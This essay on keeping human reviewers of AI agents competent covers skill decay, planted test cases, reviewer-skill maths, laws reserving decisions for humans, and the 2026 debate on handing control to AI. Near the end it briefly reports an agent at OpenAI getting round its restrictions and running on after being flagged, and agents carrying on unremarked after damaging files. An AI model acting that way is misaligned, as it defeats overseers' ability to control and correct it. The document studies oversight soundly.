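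Three years later, the Department of Transportation's auditors examined the result in *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (DOT Office of Inspector General, 2016). The FAA estimated that pilots used automation for 90% of flight time, but it was not well placed to determine how often they flew by hand and had not checked whether airlines had increased manual flying since 2013. The auditors cited a 2010 Flight Safety Foundation study in which pilots needed a score of 4 out of 5 to meet FAA standards. Their average scores ranged from 2.4 for holding patterns to 3.2 for takeoffs.

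The FAA had little information about pilots' monitoring skills either. Only 5 of the 19 simulator training plans that the auditors reviewed specifically mentioned monitoring. Inspectors told the auditors that they did not know how to assess it, except by listening for the phrases pilots say aloud when they notice a change.

*Maintaining Manual Skills* (Werfelman, 2017) reported that the FAA repeated its call for manual flying that year. The FAA's *Flightpath Management* (2022) recommends that airlines identify suitable opportunities for manual flying, but it is also not binding. Practice in Europe varies widely. *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), from the European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA), reports that some airlines require full automation except during takeoff and landing, while others encourage pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain altitude.

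Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots in which recent flying predicted performance on a precise manual approach better than total experience did. This is some evidence for requiring recent practice rather than years of service. It doesn't show that three landings are enough, or that a rule would help as much as the correlation suggests, since pilots with more recent practice may differ in other ways.

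Gan and Gan suggest that an organisation could apply the structure of the reactor rules to people who check an AI system's work. Reviewers would do a minimum amount of unaided checking, take regular unaided tests, and return to reviewing under supervision if they fell below the minimum. The organisation would set the minimum by finding out how much practice reviewers need to detect enough errors. For the payment service, checking ten changes a month unaided might be plenty of practice for server restarts but too little for the rules on retrying transfers.

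### Planted cases

A planted case is a known error inserted among real cases to test whether a reviewer catches it. Airports plant cases with a technique called threat image projection. Software adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, and the screener decides whether to stop the bag. The screener then learns that the threat was fictional. Airports can use the results to decide who needs more training, and screeners see more threats than they otherwise would.

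It is much harder to tell whether this helps screeners find real threats, because they are so rare. The experiments on rare targets described earlier suggest that it could help if screeners see enough planted threats and learn whether they were right, though false alarms would probably rise too. A few planted cases without feedback may not help much, since the radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study still missed 30% of the cancers planted in their normal work.

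For agent approvals, the software could show an engineer a change to the retry rules that resembles the agent's real proposals but would pay some merchants twice. To make sure the change never reached the live service, whatever the engineer answered, the operator could direct planted changes to a copy that handles no real money. After the engineer answered, the software would reveal the test and explain the error, giving feedback that engineers seldom get from ordinary reviewing.

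Immediate disclosure also helps engineers report real attacks and mistakes. An engineer who refuses a dangerous request might otherwise assume it was a test and not report it. If the software always identifies planted cases right after the engineer answers, an engineer who sees no such message knows the agent really proposed the action and somebody should investigate.

Planted cases mainly counter reluctance to refuse, and the signal detection model shows when adding them is worthwhile. Suppose an engineer with a d′ of 2 reviews 1,000 real requests, 10 of them harmful. Adding 42 planted errors raises the prevalence of requests that should be refused from 1% to 5%. The table assumes that the engineer sets the best threshold for the prevalence they experience.

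| How the engineer weighs a miss against a false alarm | Planted errors | Real harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 0 | 1.0 of 10 | Fewer than 1 |
| Equally | 42 | 3.2 of 10 | 7 |
| A miss is 50 times as bad | 0 | 7.5 of 10 | 89 |
| A miss is 50 times as bad | 42 | 9.3 of 10 | 300 |

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, planting errors greatly helps the engineer who weighs the two equally, because it prevents about two harmful actions and adds only about six refusals. The engineer who already gives misses their proper weight stops slightly fewer than two more harmful actions but refuses about 211 more harmless ones, which does more harm than good. An operator should therefore measure hit rates and false-alarm rates before adding many planted cases. In practice, people adjust less than the model predicts, so both effects would probably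 be smaller.

Planted cases can also show the operator when to intervene. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed case could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They also warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could reuse the results to judge employees' performance. If engineers' pay depended on their scores, they might learn to recognise the planted cases instead of checking every request. A single miss is also weak evidence about an engineer's performance, because someone who catches 80% of planted errors will miss at least one in a set of five about two-thirds of the time.

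The choice of planted errors also matters. Gan and Gan note that a test measures only how well people detect the kinds of error it includes. Engineers who are tested with a duplicate payment every week may become very good at noticing those and still miss a change that sends money to the wrong country.

### Training with failures and deciding first

Another way to counter excessive trust is to let people see the automation fail while they are learning to use it. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, tested this with 24 people in a process control simulation. An automated aid diagnosed faults and recommended how to handle them. Participants who experienced its failures in training later checked its recommendations more thoroughly than the others did, but they still did not check everything they needed to. Following wrong advice was associated with particularly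 poor checking.

This fits the earlier evidence that training has not prevented automation bias, but it also suggests what the training should include. Telling new engineers that the agent can make mistakes gives them little reason to doubt a particular change. Letting them approve a plausible but faulty retry rule in a simulator shows them what a convincing mistake looks like. The effect may fade after months of good performance by the agent, so the operator would probably have to repeat the exercise. The experiment was too short to show how often.

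People can also form their own view before they see the machine's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two other ways of making people think harder about an AI system's suggestions. The 199 participants chose ingredients to substitute in meals. Some decided first and could revise their choice after seeing the suggestion, some saw the suggestion only if they asked for it, and some saw it only after a delay. As a group, these designs reduced overreliance compared with simply showing the suggestion and an explanation. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

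With an ordinary approval request, the engineer can't decide before seeing the agent's proposal, because the request contains it. The payment service's software could instead show the engineer the failed transfers and their history, ask for a one-line decision, and only then reveal that the agent wants to retry them. If the engineer wrote "wait until the records move ends", the disagreement would be obvious. Mitchell and colleagues add that a record of the initial decision helps with later audits. It would also show how often engineers abandon a correct decision after seeing the agent's proposal.

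If writing a decision takes two extra minutes, doing so for 20 requests adds 40 minutes to the day, and doing so for all 1,000 of the agent's actions would add more than 33 hours. Deciding first is therefore practical only for a short list of reserved actions. Engineers may resent it even then, and an operator that judges the design by user satisfaction is likely to remove it.

### Who bears the errors of unaided practice

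Deciding before they see the agent's answer gives engineers practice at judgement, but they still see that answer before their decision takes effect. Working without any AI gives them fuller practice, though someone is worse off if the AI would have done better.

Suppose the agent makes one harmful change in 1,000 and an engineer working by hand makes one in 200. If engineers write 20 of the day's changes themselves, they cause 0.08 more harmful changes a day than the agent would, or about one more every two and a half weeks. If each harmful change that gets through costs $20,000, this practice costs up to $1,600 a day in addition to the engineers' time. Merchants might bear part of that loss, even though the practice mainly benefits other merchants in some future outage.

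This problem is harder in hospitals. If AI helps doctors find polyps, patients examined without it bear a higher risk so that doctors can stay in practice. There is no added risk if AI doesn't help, which may be true for the experienced Norwegian doctors in Pedersen and colleagues' study, who did no better with it. An operator therefore needs to compare unaided and assisted work before judging how risky live practice is.

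Parallel decisions avoid exposing anyone to the extra errors. The engineer writes a change or decides what to do about a request without seeing the agent's answer, but only the agent's version goes through the normal approval process. The software shows the two side by side. Where they differ, a colleague can work out which was better, so the engineer gets feedback. Sometimes the comparison will also reveal a mistake by the agent.

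However, an engineer may take less care over a decision that has no effect. When a change is easy to reverse, an operator could counter this by sometimes using the engineer's version, without saying in advance when. Parallel work also can't show what would have happened if the service had followed the engineer's decision, so engineers learn less from it about changes whose effects are hard to predict.

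Live unaided work makes most sense when mistakes are easy to undo and conditions are favourable. EASA similarly recommends that airlines consider the weather, traffic, workload and crew's experience when choosing when to practise manual flying, and use flight data to check whether pilots are flying less precisely. For the payment service, engineers could make routine configuration changes by hand on a quiet afternoon, but practise freezing accounts only in parallel or in a simulator.

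### How much skill to hold in reserve

Practice keeps skill from fading, but an operator also needs to know how much skill is enough. Gan and Gan's calculation begins with the hit rate that reviewers must achieve when the automated checker is unavailable, and the false-alarm rate that the operator can tolerate. These two rates determine the required d′, which gives the required skill:

required skill = (required d′)² − baseline

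The baseline for untrained people is again 0.25. If reviewers must catch 80% of errors with a false-alarm rate of 5%, they need a d′ of 0.84 + 1.64, or about 2.49. Squaring this and subtracting the baseline gives a required skill of 5.93. The requirement rises steeply with the hit rate, and falls if the operator accepts more false alarms:

| Required hit rate | Skill needed with 5% false alarms | Skill needed with 20% false alarms |
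|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.46 | 0.46 |
| 80% | 5.93 | 2.58 |
| 90% | 8.31 | 4.26 |
| 99% | 15.5 | 9.8 |

Planning to refuse more requests during an outage can therefore replace a large amount of training, provided that the service can tolerate the delays.

Reviewers need more than the required skill when the outage begins, because they may lose some of it before new training takes effect. Let q be the share of skill they keep from one period to the next, and L the number of periods before training started at the beginning of the outage first counts. The skill they need at the start is

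q^−(L−1) × required skill

Suppose engineers keep 90% of their skill each month and new training takes four months (L = 4) to improve it. If they start with the required skill, they have 90% of it after one month, 81% after two and 72.9% after three. To still have enough after three months, they must start with about 1.372 times the requirement, which is 1 ÷ 0.9³. The exponent is L − 1 because the new training takes effect in the fourth month.

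A team that starts by catching 80% of errors would catch about 69% by the third month. To stay at or above 80% throughout, it would need to catch about 89% at the start.

The multiplier grows quickly when training is slow or skill fades fast:

| Share of skill kept each month (q) | Training counts after 4 months | After 6 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.17 | 1.29 | 1.76 |
| 90% | 1.37 | 1.69 | 3.19 |
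| 85% | 1.63 | 2.25 | 5.98 |

If an operator has to hire engineers and train them for a year, maintaining a large enough reserve could be impractical. It may be cheaper to shorten the delay, for example by keeping a few former team members on contract. If training already under way includes enough scheduled practice to restore the tenth of the required skill that engineers lose each month, they need only the required skill at the start. The reserve can also be smaller if the outage will be short, or if checking by hand during the outage keeps people in practice.

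The operator has to measure these quantities for its own reviewers. It can estimate d′ by switching off the checker and testing them on planted errors and on changes known to be harmless. It can estimate L from how long earlier trainees took to become competent. To estimate q, it has to test the same people repeatedly and record how much they practised between tests, so that it can separate forgetting from learning.

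Luck can distort the estimate of q. Engineers who score unusually well on one test will tend to score lower on the next even if they have forgotten nothing, which makes skill appear to fade faster than it does. Gan and Gan suggest splitting each test into two halves and using one half to correct for chance in the other. Without this correction, an operator with a four-month delay might estimate q at 80% when it is really 90%, and would then maintain nearly twice the required skill when 1.37 times would be enough.

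### Why small tests miss a slow decline

A single test often can't show whether skill is fading. The uncertainty in d′ depends on the hit rate H, the false-alarm rate F, and the numbers of harmful and harmless cases, n₁ and n₂:

variance of d′ ≈ H(1−H)/(n₁φ(z(H))²) + F(1−F)/(n₂φ(z(F))²)

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a given point, and the standard error is the square root of the variance. For a hit rate of 50% on 100 harmful cases and a false-alarm rate of 5% on 100 harmless cases, d′ is 1.64 with a standard error of about 0.25.

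Suppose the team loses 15% of its trained skill in one period. If its false-alarm rate stays the same, its hit rate falls from 50% to about 45%, so it catches about five fewer of the 100 planted errors. But the number caught varies by about five between tests by chance alone. To have an 80% chance of detecting this loss between two tests at the 5% significance level, the operator would need roughly 7,500 harmful and 7,500 harmless cases in each test.

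Waiting makes the decline easier to detect but also more serious. After ten periods without practice, the team's hit rate would be 21.5%. Two tests with 100 cases of each kind would still have only about a 60% chance of detecting the fall in d′. Most of the uncertainty comes from the harmless cases, because a 5% false-alarm rate produces only about five false alarms in 100. Using 400 harmless cases in each test raises the chance of detecting the fall to about 90%. Adding these cases takes fairly little work, since most of the agent's past changes were harmless and can be used once somebody has verified them.

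An engineer who sees one planted error each working day needs 100 working days to complete a 100-error test, and their skill may change over that time. Ten engineers could complete it together in two weeks. Their combined score would show whether the team can meet its target, but it could hide one engineer who catches almost nothing and reviews alone at night. To assess individuals, the operator would have to use longer tests and accept that small changes will go unnoticed.

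The same cases can test the automated checker. If Gan and Gan are right that evidence from people and the checker can be added together, reviewers with a d′ of 1.64 and a checker with a d′ of 2.5 should together reach about 2.99. A lower combined d′ suggests that they miss the same errors or that reviewers defer to the checker too much. It could also mean that the checker reports only "pass" or "fail", which discards some of its evidence.

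Retesting the checker on errors planted in current work can also reveal a failure that nobody has reported. For example, a scanner may keep running after a database change but no longer recognise the kinds of change it has to check. If its d′ falls, the operator can pause risky changes and start retraining reviewers while they still have some skill left.

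## The reasons for reserving decisions, and how existing rules do it

How much an operator should spend on keeping engineers in practice and testing them depends on why it reserves a decision. The usual reason is that a person will catch the agent's errors. Other reasons concern who has the right to decide, and they can hold even if the agent judges better than any person. Suppose the payment service's agent proposes to freeze the account of a shopkeeper it suspects of fraud. An engineer who reviews the freeze might notice that the agent has misread a refund. The shopkeeper may also feel entitled to put their case to a human before losing access to the money, however accurate the agent is.

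### Catching errors

Every checker misses something, so an extra checker with different weaknesses should catch some of what the others miss. How much a person adds depends on the checks already in place. In Anthropic's trial, adding the testers' refusals to the classifier's would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to only 89.6%. An operator that only wants fewer errors might do better to add a second classifier.

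A human veto can make decisions worse. Suppose the agent is right about 98% of the freezes it proposes. An engineer who judges the same cases is right 90% of the time, and the engineer's mistakes are unrelated to the agent's. Out of 1,000 proposed freezes, 20 are unjustified, and the engineer stops 18 of them. The engineer also stops 98 of the 980 justified ones, so more than four in five vetoes are wrong. Even before counting the engineer's time, the veto is worth having only if wrongly freezing an account is at least 5.4 times (98 ÷ 18) as bad as letting a fraudster continue.

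The best reply is that AI checkers may share the agent's blind spots. A forged invoice that fools the agent may also fool a classifier built on a similar model, while an engineer who phones the shopkeeper has separate evidence. The operator can test whether the engineer catches errors that the AI checkers miss. If the engineer no longer does, perhaps because a new model has arrived or the engineer's skill has faded, this reason for reserving the decision no longer applies.

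### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

Consent is the most familiar of the other reasons. A surgeon may know better than a patient whether an operation will help, but the patient still decides. Consent reserves the decision for the person it affects, so an employee's approval is not enough. If the agent proposes to move the shopkeeper's savings into a different account, the shopkeeper has to agree. The main objection is that people can also consent to delegation. A shopkeeper who has freely told the agent to manage the savings may find having to approve each transfer disrespectful as well as tedious. But delegation respects the shopkeeper's wishes only if the shopkeeper understands what has been handed over and can take it back. People easily hand over more authority than they meant to, as many Claude Code users do when they write very broad allow-rules.

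Democratic authority applies to decisions that bind people who never agreed to them, such as laws, taxes and arrests. Officials may make these decisions because voters can remove them or the politicians who appoint them. An AI system that wrote better laws would still lack that authority. However, legislatures already delegate to people nobody elected, such as central bankers, and could also delegate to AI. This seems legitimate as long as the legislature understands the results well enough to change or end the delegation. That is hard to do. The EU's own AI Office, for example, has to draw much of its expertise from the organisations it regulates, according to the World Economic Forum article.

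Accountability requires that somebody can explain a harmful decision and bear the consequences. An AI model cannot pay damages or lose a licence, so organisations often name a responsible person. In her 2019 paper *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Elish described how the nearest human operator in a complex automated system can absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the system and the company behind it. The title compares the operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A reviewer without the time, information or real power to refuse provides only someone to blame.

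After one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver had been watching a video and could have braked, so the person blamed did have the power to act. But federal investigators also faulted Uber for lacking adequate ways to address its drivers' complacency, a problem that research had predicted decades earlier.

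A nominal reviewer may also take less care. Hallsworth points out in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?* that people feel less motivated and less responsible when they think they cannot affect the outcome. Accountability is therefore a better reason to hold responsible whoever designed the process and can change it than to add a signature to every decision. At the payment service, that person might be the manager who sets how many requests each engineer must answer per hour.

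Finally, people may have a right to be heard by a person before, or soon after, a decision that seriously harms them. The shopkeeper may have an explanation that fits none of the agent's categories, and being answered by someone who could be in the same position is a form of respect. But human hearings can be slow, inconsistent and prejudiced, and some people would prefer a quick and correct decision from a machine. A hearing is also useless if the listener cannot change the result. Letting the agent decide and a human hear appeals would save time, but would help only the people who appeal.

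Skill matters for all of these reasons, though the skill required may differ. A patient has to understand what an operation might do to their life, but not how to perform it. Someone who hears the shopkeeper's appeal has to recognise when a new fact changes the case, which is close to what a reviewer does when checking for errors. If the person hearing the appeal no longer understands how fraud works, the shopkeeper doesn't really get a hearing, even though a human is listening.

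### What the main rules reserve

Laws and government statements mix these reasons, often without naming them. The table gives an interpretation of four examples.

| Rule | What it reserves | Main reason | Competence it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the EU's data protection law | Decisions with serious effects on a person | A right to be heard, and protection from errors | Enough to change the decision |
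| Articles 14 and 26 of the EU's AI Act | The power to override or stop high-risk systems, and the confirmation of biometric matches | Catching errors | Necessary competence and training |
| California's SB 1120 | Denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical need | Catching errors, and accountability | A licence, and competence in the clinical issue |
| US–China statement of November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Authority and accountability, and protection from errors | None stated |

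Three of the four require some competence, but unlike the rules for reactor operators and airline pilots, none sets a minimum amount of recent practice.

### Article 22 and meaningful involvement

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons, gives people a qualified right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Freezing a sole trader's account would probably have such an effect, while restarting a server would not.

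A ban protects more people than a right they must invoke. The Article 29 Working Party, a group of national data protection authorities, read Article 22 as a ban. According to Bird & Bird's *Article 29 Working Party Guidelines on Automated Decision-Making and Profiling*, the group allowed exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. The National Law Review lists the accompanying safeguards, which include rights to obtain human intervention and to challenge the decision. People who consent to a machine's decision can therefore still ask a human to intervene afterwards.

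Because the article covers only decisions made *solely* by machine, a company can avoid it by involving a person. The British regulator once called it debatable whether human involvement at any stage would be enough. Hunton Andrews Kurth's *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling* describes the Working Party's stricter test, under which the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data, including anything the affected person adds. IAPP's *WP29 releases guidelines on profiling under the GDPR* says that human involvement does not count if, for example, employees rubber-stamp automatically generated profiles.

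The EU's Court of Justice closed another gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency Schufa. The court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score to decide whether to offer a contract. Article 22 therefore still applies when a bank employee nearly always follows the score.

The test of meaningful involvement addresses several of the ways a veto can fail. It rules out a reviewer who lacks context, and it requires competence to change a decision, which implies that the reviewer still has the skill. But it doesn't set a hit rate that reviewers must reach or a schedule for testing them, and a regulator could not tell from how rarely reviewers overturn a freeze whether they are paying attention.

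In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a wider package of changes. EDRi (2026), a digital rights group, objected that the new text would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed a compromise text from the Council, which represents the member states, because it appeared to drop the change. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) shows that the member states were still negotiating the package in late May 2026. Britain has already relaxed its version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which allows most significant automated decisions as long as people can contest them and obtain human intervention. This replaces reserving the decision for a human in advance with a right to appeal it afterwards.

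### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit, but it does not generally require a human to approve each output. As Gan and Gan summarise it, Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and to take account of automation bias. The article also covers the ability to interpret the output, disregard it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use the systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

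Article 26 of the Act requires overseers to have the skills for the job, so Hallsworth's claim that the Act does not address this is true only of Article 14. Gan and Gan make the more accurate criticism that the Act does not specify how people stay competent once AI does the routine work. An employer could train its overseers thoroughly in the first year, never test them again, and plausibly argue that it had complied. The World Economic Forum article argues that a regulation can guarantee that a person is able to intervene, but not that the person can tell when to do so.

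The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd from camera footage. Under Article 14, nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. If each reviewer wrongly confirms 10% of false matches, and their mistakes are independent, both will confirm only 1%. However, a second reviewer also means that more true matches are rejected. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of true matches, both will confirm only about 90%.

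The benefit depends on the two officers checking separately. If both see the system's confidence score, or each other's answer, they tend to make the same mistakes, and each may rely on the other to look carefully. EU or national lawmakers can also waive the two-person rule where they consider it disproportionate for policing, migration, border control or asylum, areas in which a false match can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

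These duties do not apply yet. Digital Policy Alert records that the European Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed in May 2026 to amend the Act and set fixed application dates. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, gives two dates for high-risk systems. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, including hiring, credit and biometric identification. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

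### Cigna's denials and the laws on health insurance

A decision reserved for a human can become a formality. Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer rejects it on medical grounds. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, a 2023 ProPublica investigation by Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, describes how the insurer Cigna met this requirement. A computer system checked whether Cigna considered each test or procedure acceptable for the patient's diagnosis. If it did not, a company doctor signed the denial, generally without opening the patient's file.

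Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total, whereas spending two minutes on each claim would have taken 10,000 hours. One former Cigna doctor said that denying 50 claims at once took about ten seconds.

Cigna replied that the system was a simple way to speed up payment for routine services, and that nobody was refused care because the reviews took place after treatment. Patients could still get an unexpected bill. They could appeal, but Cigna expected only about 5% to do so. Nothing suggests that the doctors were tired or had lost their skills. Even a highly skilled doctor could not have assessed a patient's circumstances in 1.2 seconds, and the process did not require them to. Judged against the reasons for reserving decisions, the review supplied a licensed person's name,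 but it could catch almost no errors and gave patients no hearing.

California's SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025, responds to this kind of practice. It bars AI systems and other software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or other health professional competent in the specific clinical issue may decide medical necessity, and they must consider the patient's history and individual circumstances. The prohibition does not list approvals. This focuses doctors' attention on the decisions that could harm a patient, but leaves the insurer to guard against wrongly approved claims.

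Other states have since passed similar laws with different limits:

- Texas, from September 2025, does not let an automated system make an adverse determination even in part.
- Nebraska, from January 2026, does not let AI be the sole basis for denying care as medically unnecessary.
- Arizona, from July 2026, requires a medical director to review each such denial individually and exercise independent medical judgement.

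Nebraska's wording resembles the "solely" in Article 22, and adding a nominal reviewer could get around it in the same way. Arizona's more directly targets signing in batches. None of these laws sets a minimum reviewing time or requires a test of whether doctors would overturn a wrong recommendation. A doctor who opens every file and agrees with the software after twenty seconds might satisfy an auditor without having judged anything. Recording the time spent on each case would at least reveal whether reviews were again averaging 1.2 seconds.

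### The decision to use nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That December, Congress passed a defence law making it US policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

One reason to reserve this decision for humans is that they can catch errors. Hallsworth recalls Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in September 1983 correctly judged that alarms of an American nuclear attack were false. But the case for human control would remain even if a machine could recognise false alarms better than Petrov did, because a decision that could kill millions belongs, if to anyone, to a leader who has the authority to make it and may have to answer for it.

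The statement is not a treaty, has no means of verification and does not define human control. It also covers only the decision, not the warnings that inform it. If AI selects the satellite data, estimates the chance of an attack and lists the possible responses, a president with a few minutes to choose is in much the same position as the reviewer who sees only the agent's account. The president would still have the authority to decide, but little basis for deciding well.

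### Green's proposal to require evidence

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by machine, some stress that officials keep the discretion to overrule the algorithm, and some require human input to be meaningful. Green found that the policies rest on the assumption that people can oversee an algorithm's decisions effectively, which the evidence does not support. He argued that the policies therefore do harm in some cases, because they make a faulty or contested algorithm appear safe and shift responsibility from the agency and the developer to a front-line official.

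His alternative puts the burden of proof on the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision and show empirical evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. Cigna's process would have failed the evidence requirement as soon as anyone inserted fifty wrongly flagged claims and counted how many the doctors stopped.

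The proposal has drawbacks. Testing takes time, a small public body may lack the staff for it, and keeping the old process in the meantime may hurt people if unaided officials make more mistakes than the algorithm would. Evidence from before adoption will also go out of date as officials lose practice, so the agency would have to repeat the test. The World Economic Forum article similarly says that rules should require a demonstrated ability to override the system, not only the presence of a reviewer.

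Where the reason for human review is a right to be heard, an agency could send test appeals with and without a fact that ought to change the decision, and check whether it does. Hit rates are the wrong evidence in these cases.

### The dispute of November 2026

The heads of the leading AI companies argued in public that month about much larger decisions. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. According to the article, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in February that society would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. He had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they made worse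 decisions.

Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that he wrote that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes, and compared the question to old arguments about autocracy. In his view, faster decisions would not justify giving up self-determination. He rejects letting AI govern, but his view is mixed on letting it complete tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, quotes him as saying that more autonomy on such tasks is often desirable and "will save a lot of lives". According to Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, he would accept limits on AI that builds the next AI systems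 too autonomously, and on uses that put people out of work faster than society can adapt.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, says that people should have "the agency over the future" and that a gradual handover to AI is a "terrible idea". EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) reports his warning that control could pass to AI by accident as well as by design. An accidental handover would include people losing the ability to make a decision that nobody chose to give up. In September he had told the UN Security Council that autonomous systems could come to make decisions that people no longer understand.

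Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, criticizes the industry's "lazy thinking" in believing that superintelligence is inevitable and that safety is the only problem left (IANS, *'Handover of society' to AI is risky as superintelligence is arriving*, 2026). He finds it hard to imagine people keeping control of systems a thousand times more capable than they are, or of AI that improves itself without constraint. He wants technology that gives everyone more agency, and pointed to Meta's call for laboratories to devote most of their computing power to serving people instead of to self-improving AI (Giella, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, 2026).

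All three reject handing society over to AI, so they disagree less about the principle than about each other's conduct. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that his post did not address his earlier remarks. Those remarks are partly compatible with the post. If the only reason for a human to control a car is to prevent crashes, that reason no longer applies once an AI crashes less often, but a better record of decisions would not give an AI the authority to govern.

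Critics doubt that this settles much. Lovely's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (2026) argues that a legitimate democratic process would begin with whether to build such AI at all. In *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei's denial matches his other public statements, but thinks that no company has a workable plan for keeping people in control of superintelligent AI once it exists. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes Ball as saying that people in the industry accept a handover because they think it is inevitable, not because they agree it is good.

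The line between governing and completing a task is also hard to draw. An agent that settles one disability benefit claim is completing a task. But if agents settle every claim in a country, and officials approve the results without being able to assess them, who counts as disabled depends in practice on the agents' habits, even though parliament still votes on the law.

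## How to choose the reserved set

Arguments about legitimacy and laws determine only part of the reserved set. They may require the payment service's operator to give the shopkeeper a hearing with a person, but they don't determine whether a person should approve a change to the rules for retrying transfers. For decisions like that, the operator has to work out where a reviewer would prevent the most harm for the attention required.

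### The usual criteria

Guidance on agents tends to repeat the same few criteria. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), for example, recommends that humans review actions that are high-impact, irreversible, external or novel, and actions in which the system has little confidence. Low-risk, reversible actions can go to automated checks.

The choice of which decisions to reserve should depend on both how severe an error would be and how likely it is. Suppose a wrongly deleted database would cost $2 million, and one deletion request in a million is wrong. The expected loss is $2 per request. If a wrong retry of failed transfers costs $20,000 and one in 500 is wrong, the expected loss is $40 per retry, so a reviewer's time is better spent on retries. Deletions still deserve some extra weight, because a loss that would bankrupt the company is worse than many small losses with the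 same total, and because nobody can reliably estimate a one-in-a-million chance.

People may also disagree about which actions are risky. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan had an AI model label 125 agent actions while playing three reviewers. The "pragmatic" reviewer considered 87 actions safe, and the "cautious" one only 45. Agreement among the three was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Human engineers might agree more or less than these simulated ones. Still, an estimate of the monetary loss is easier to debate than a label such as "high risk".

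Reversibility is a matter of degree. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 207 reports of agents misusing files, covering both incidents and demonstrated attacks. Among the reports that showed whether the user could recover, 31% described damage that was easy to repair, 29% damage that took substantial effort, and 40% damage that was at least partly permanent, though people are probably more likely to report permanent losses than easy repairs. Users also have to notice the damage before they can repair it. Most noticed immediately, but about 10% found out only later and 8% never did. A duplicate payment can in principle be reversed, but the money is harder to recover once the merchant has spent it.

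The AI's uncertainty would be an excellent criterion if agents knew when they were likely to be wrong. In the same collection of reports, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of the cases where its reaction was known. A separate AI model that scores each action for risk may not solve this. On Turan's deliberately difficult set of actions, a scoring model could stop every dangerous action only by sending nearly all the safe ones to a person too. The operator therefore has good reason to involve someone when an agent reports doubt, but can't rely much on its confidence as a reason to leave people out.

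Finally, a reviewer needs enough time to decide and then to act on the decision. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) describes an incident at OpenAI in which an agent got round its restrictions. A monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. Waiting for people also slows the work. According to Anthropic figures cited in the paper, about 80% of the time in sessions with Claude models is spent waiting for human input.

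### Whether the person knows something the AI does not

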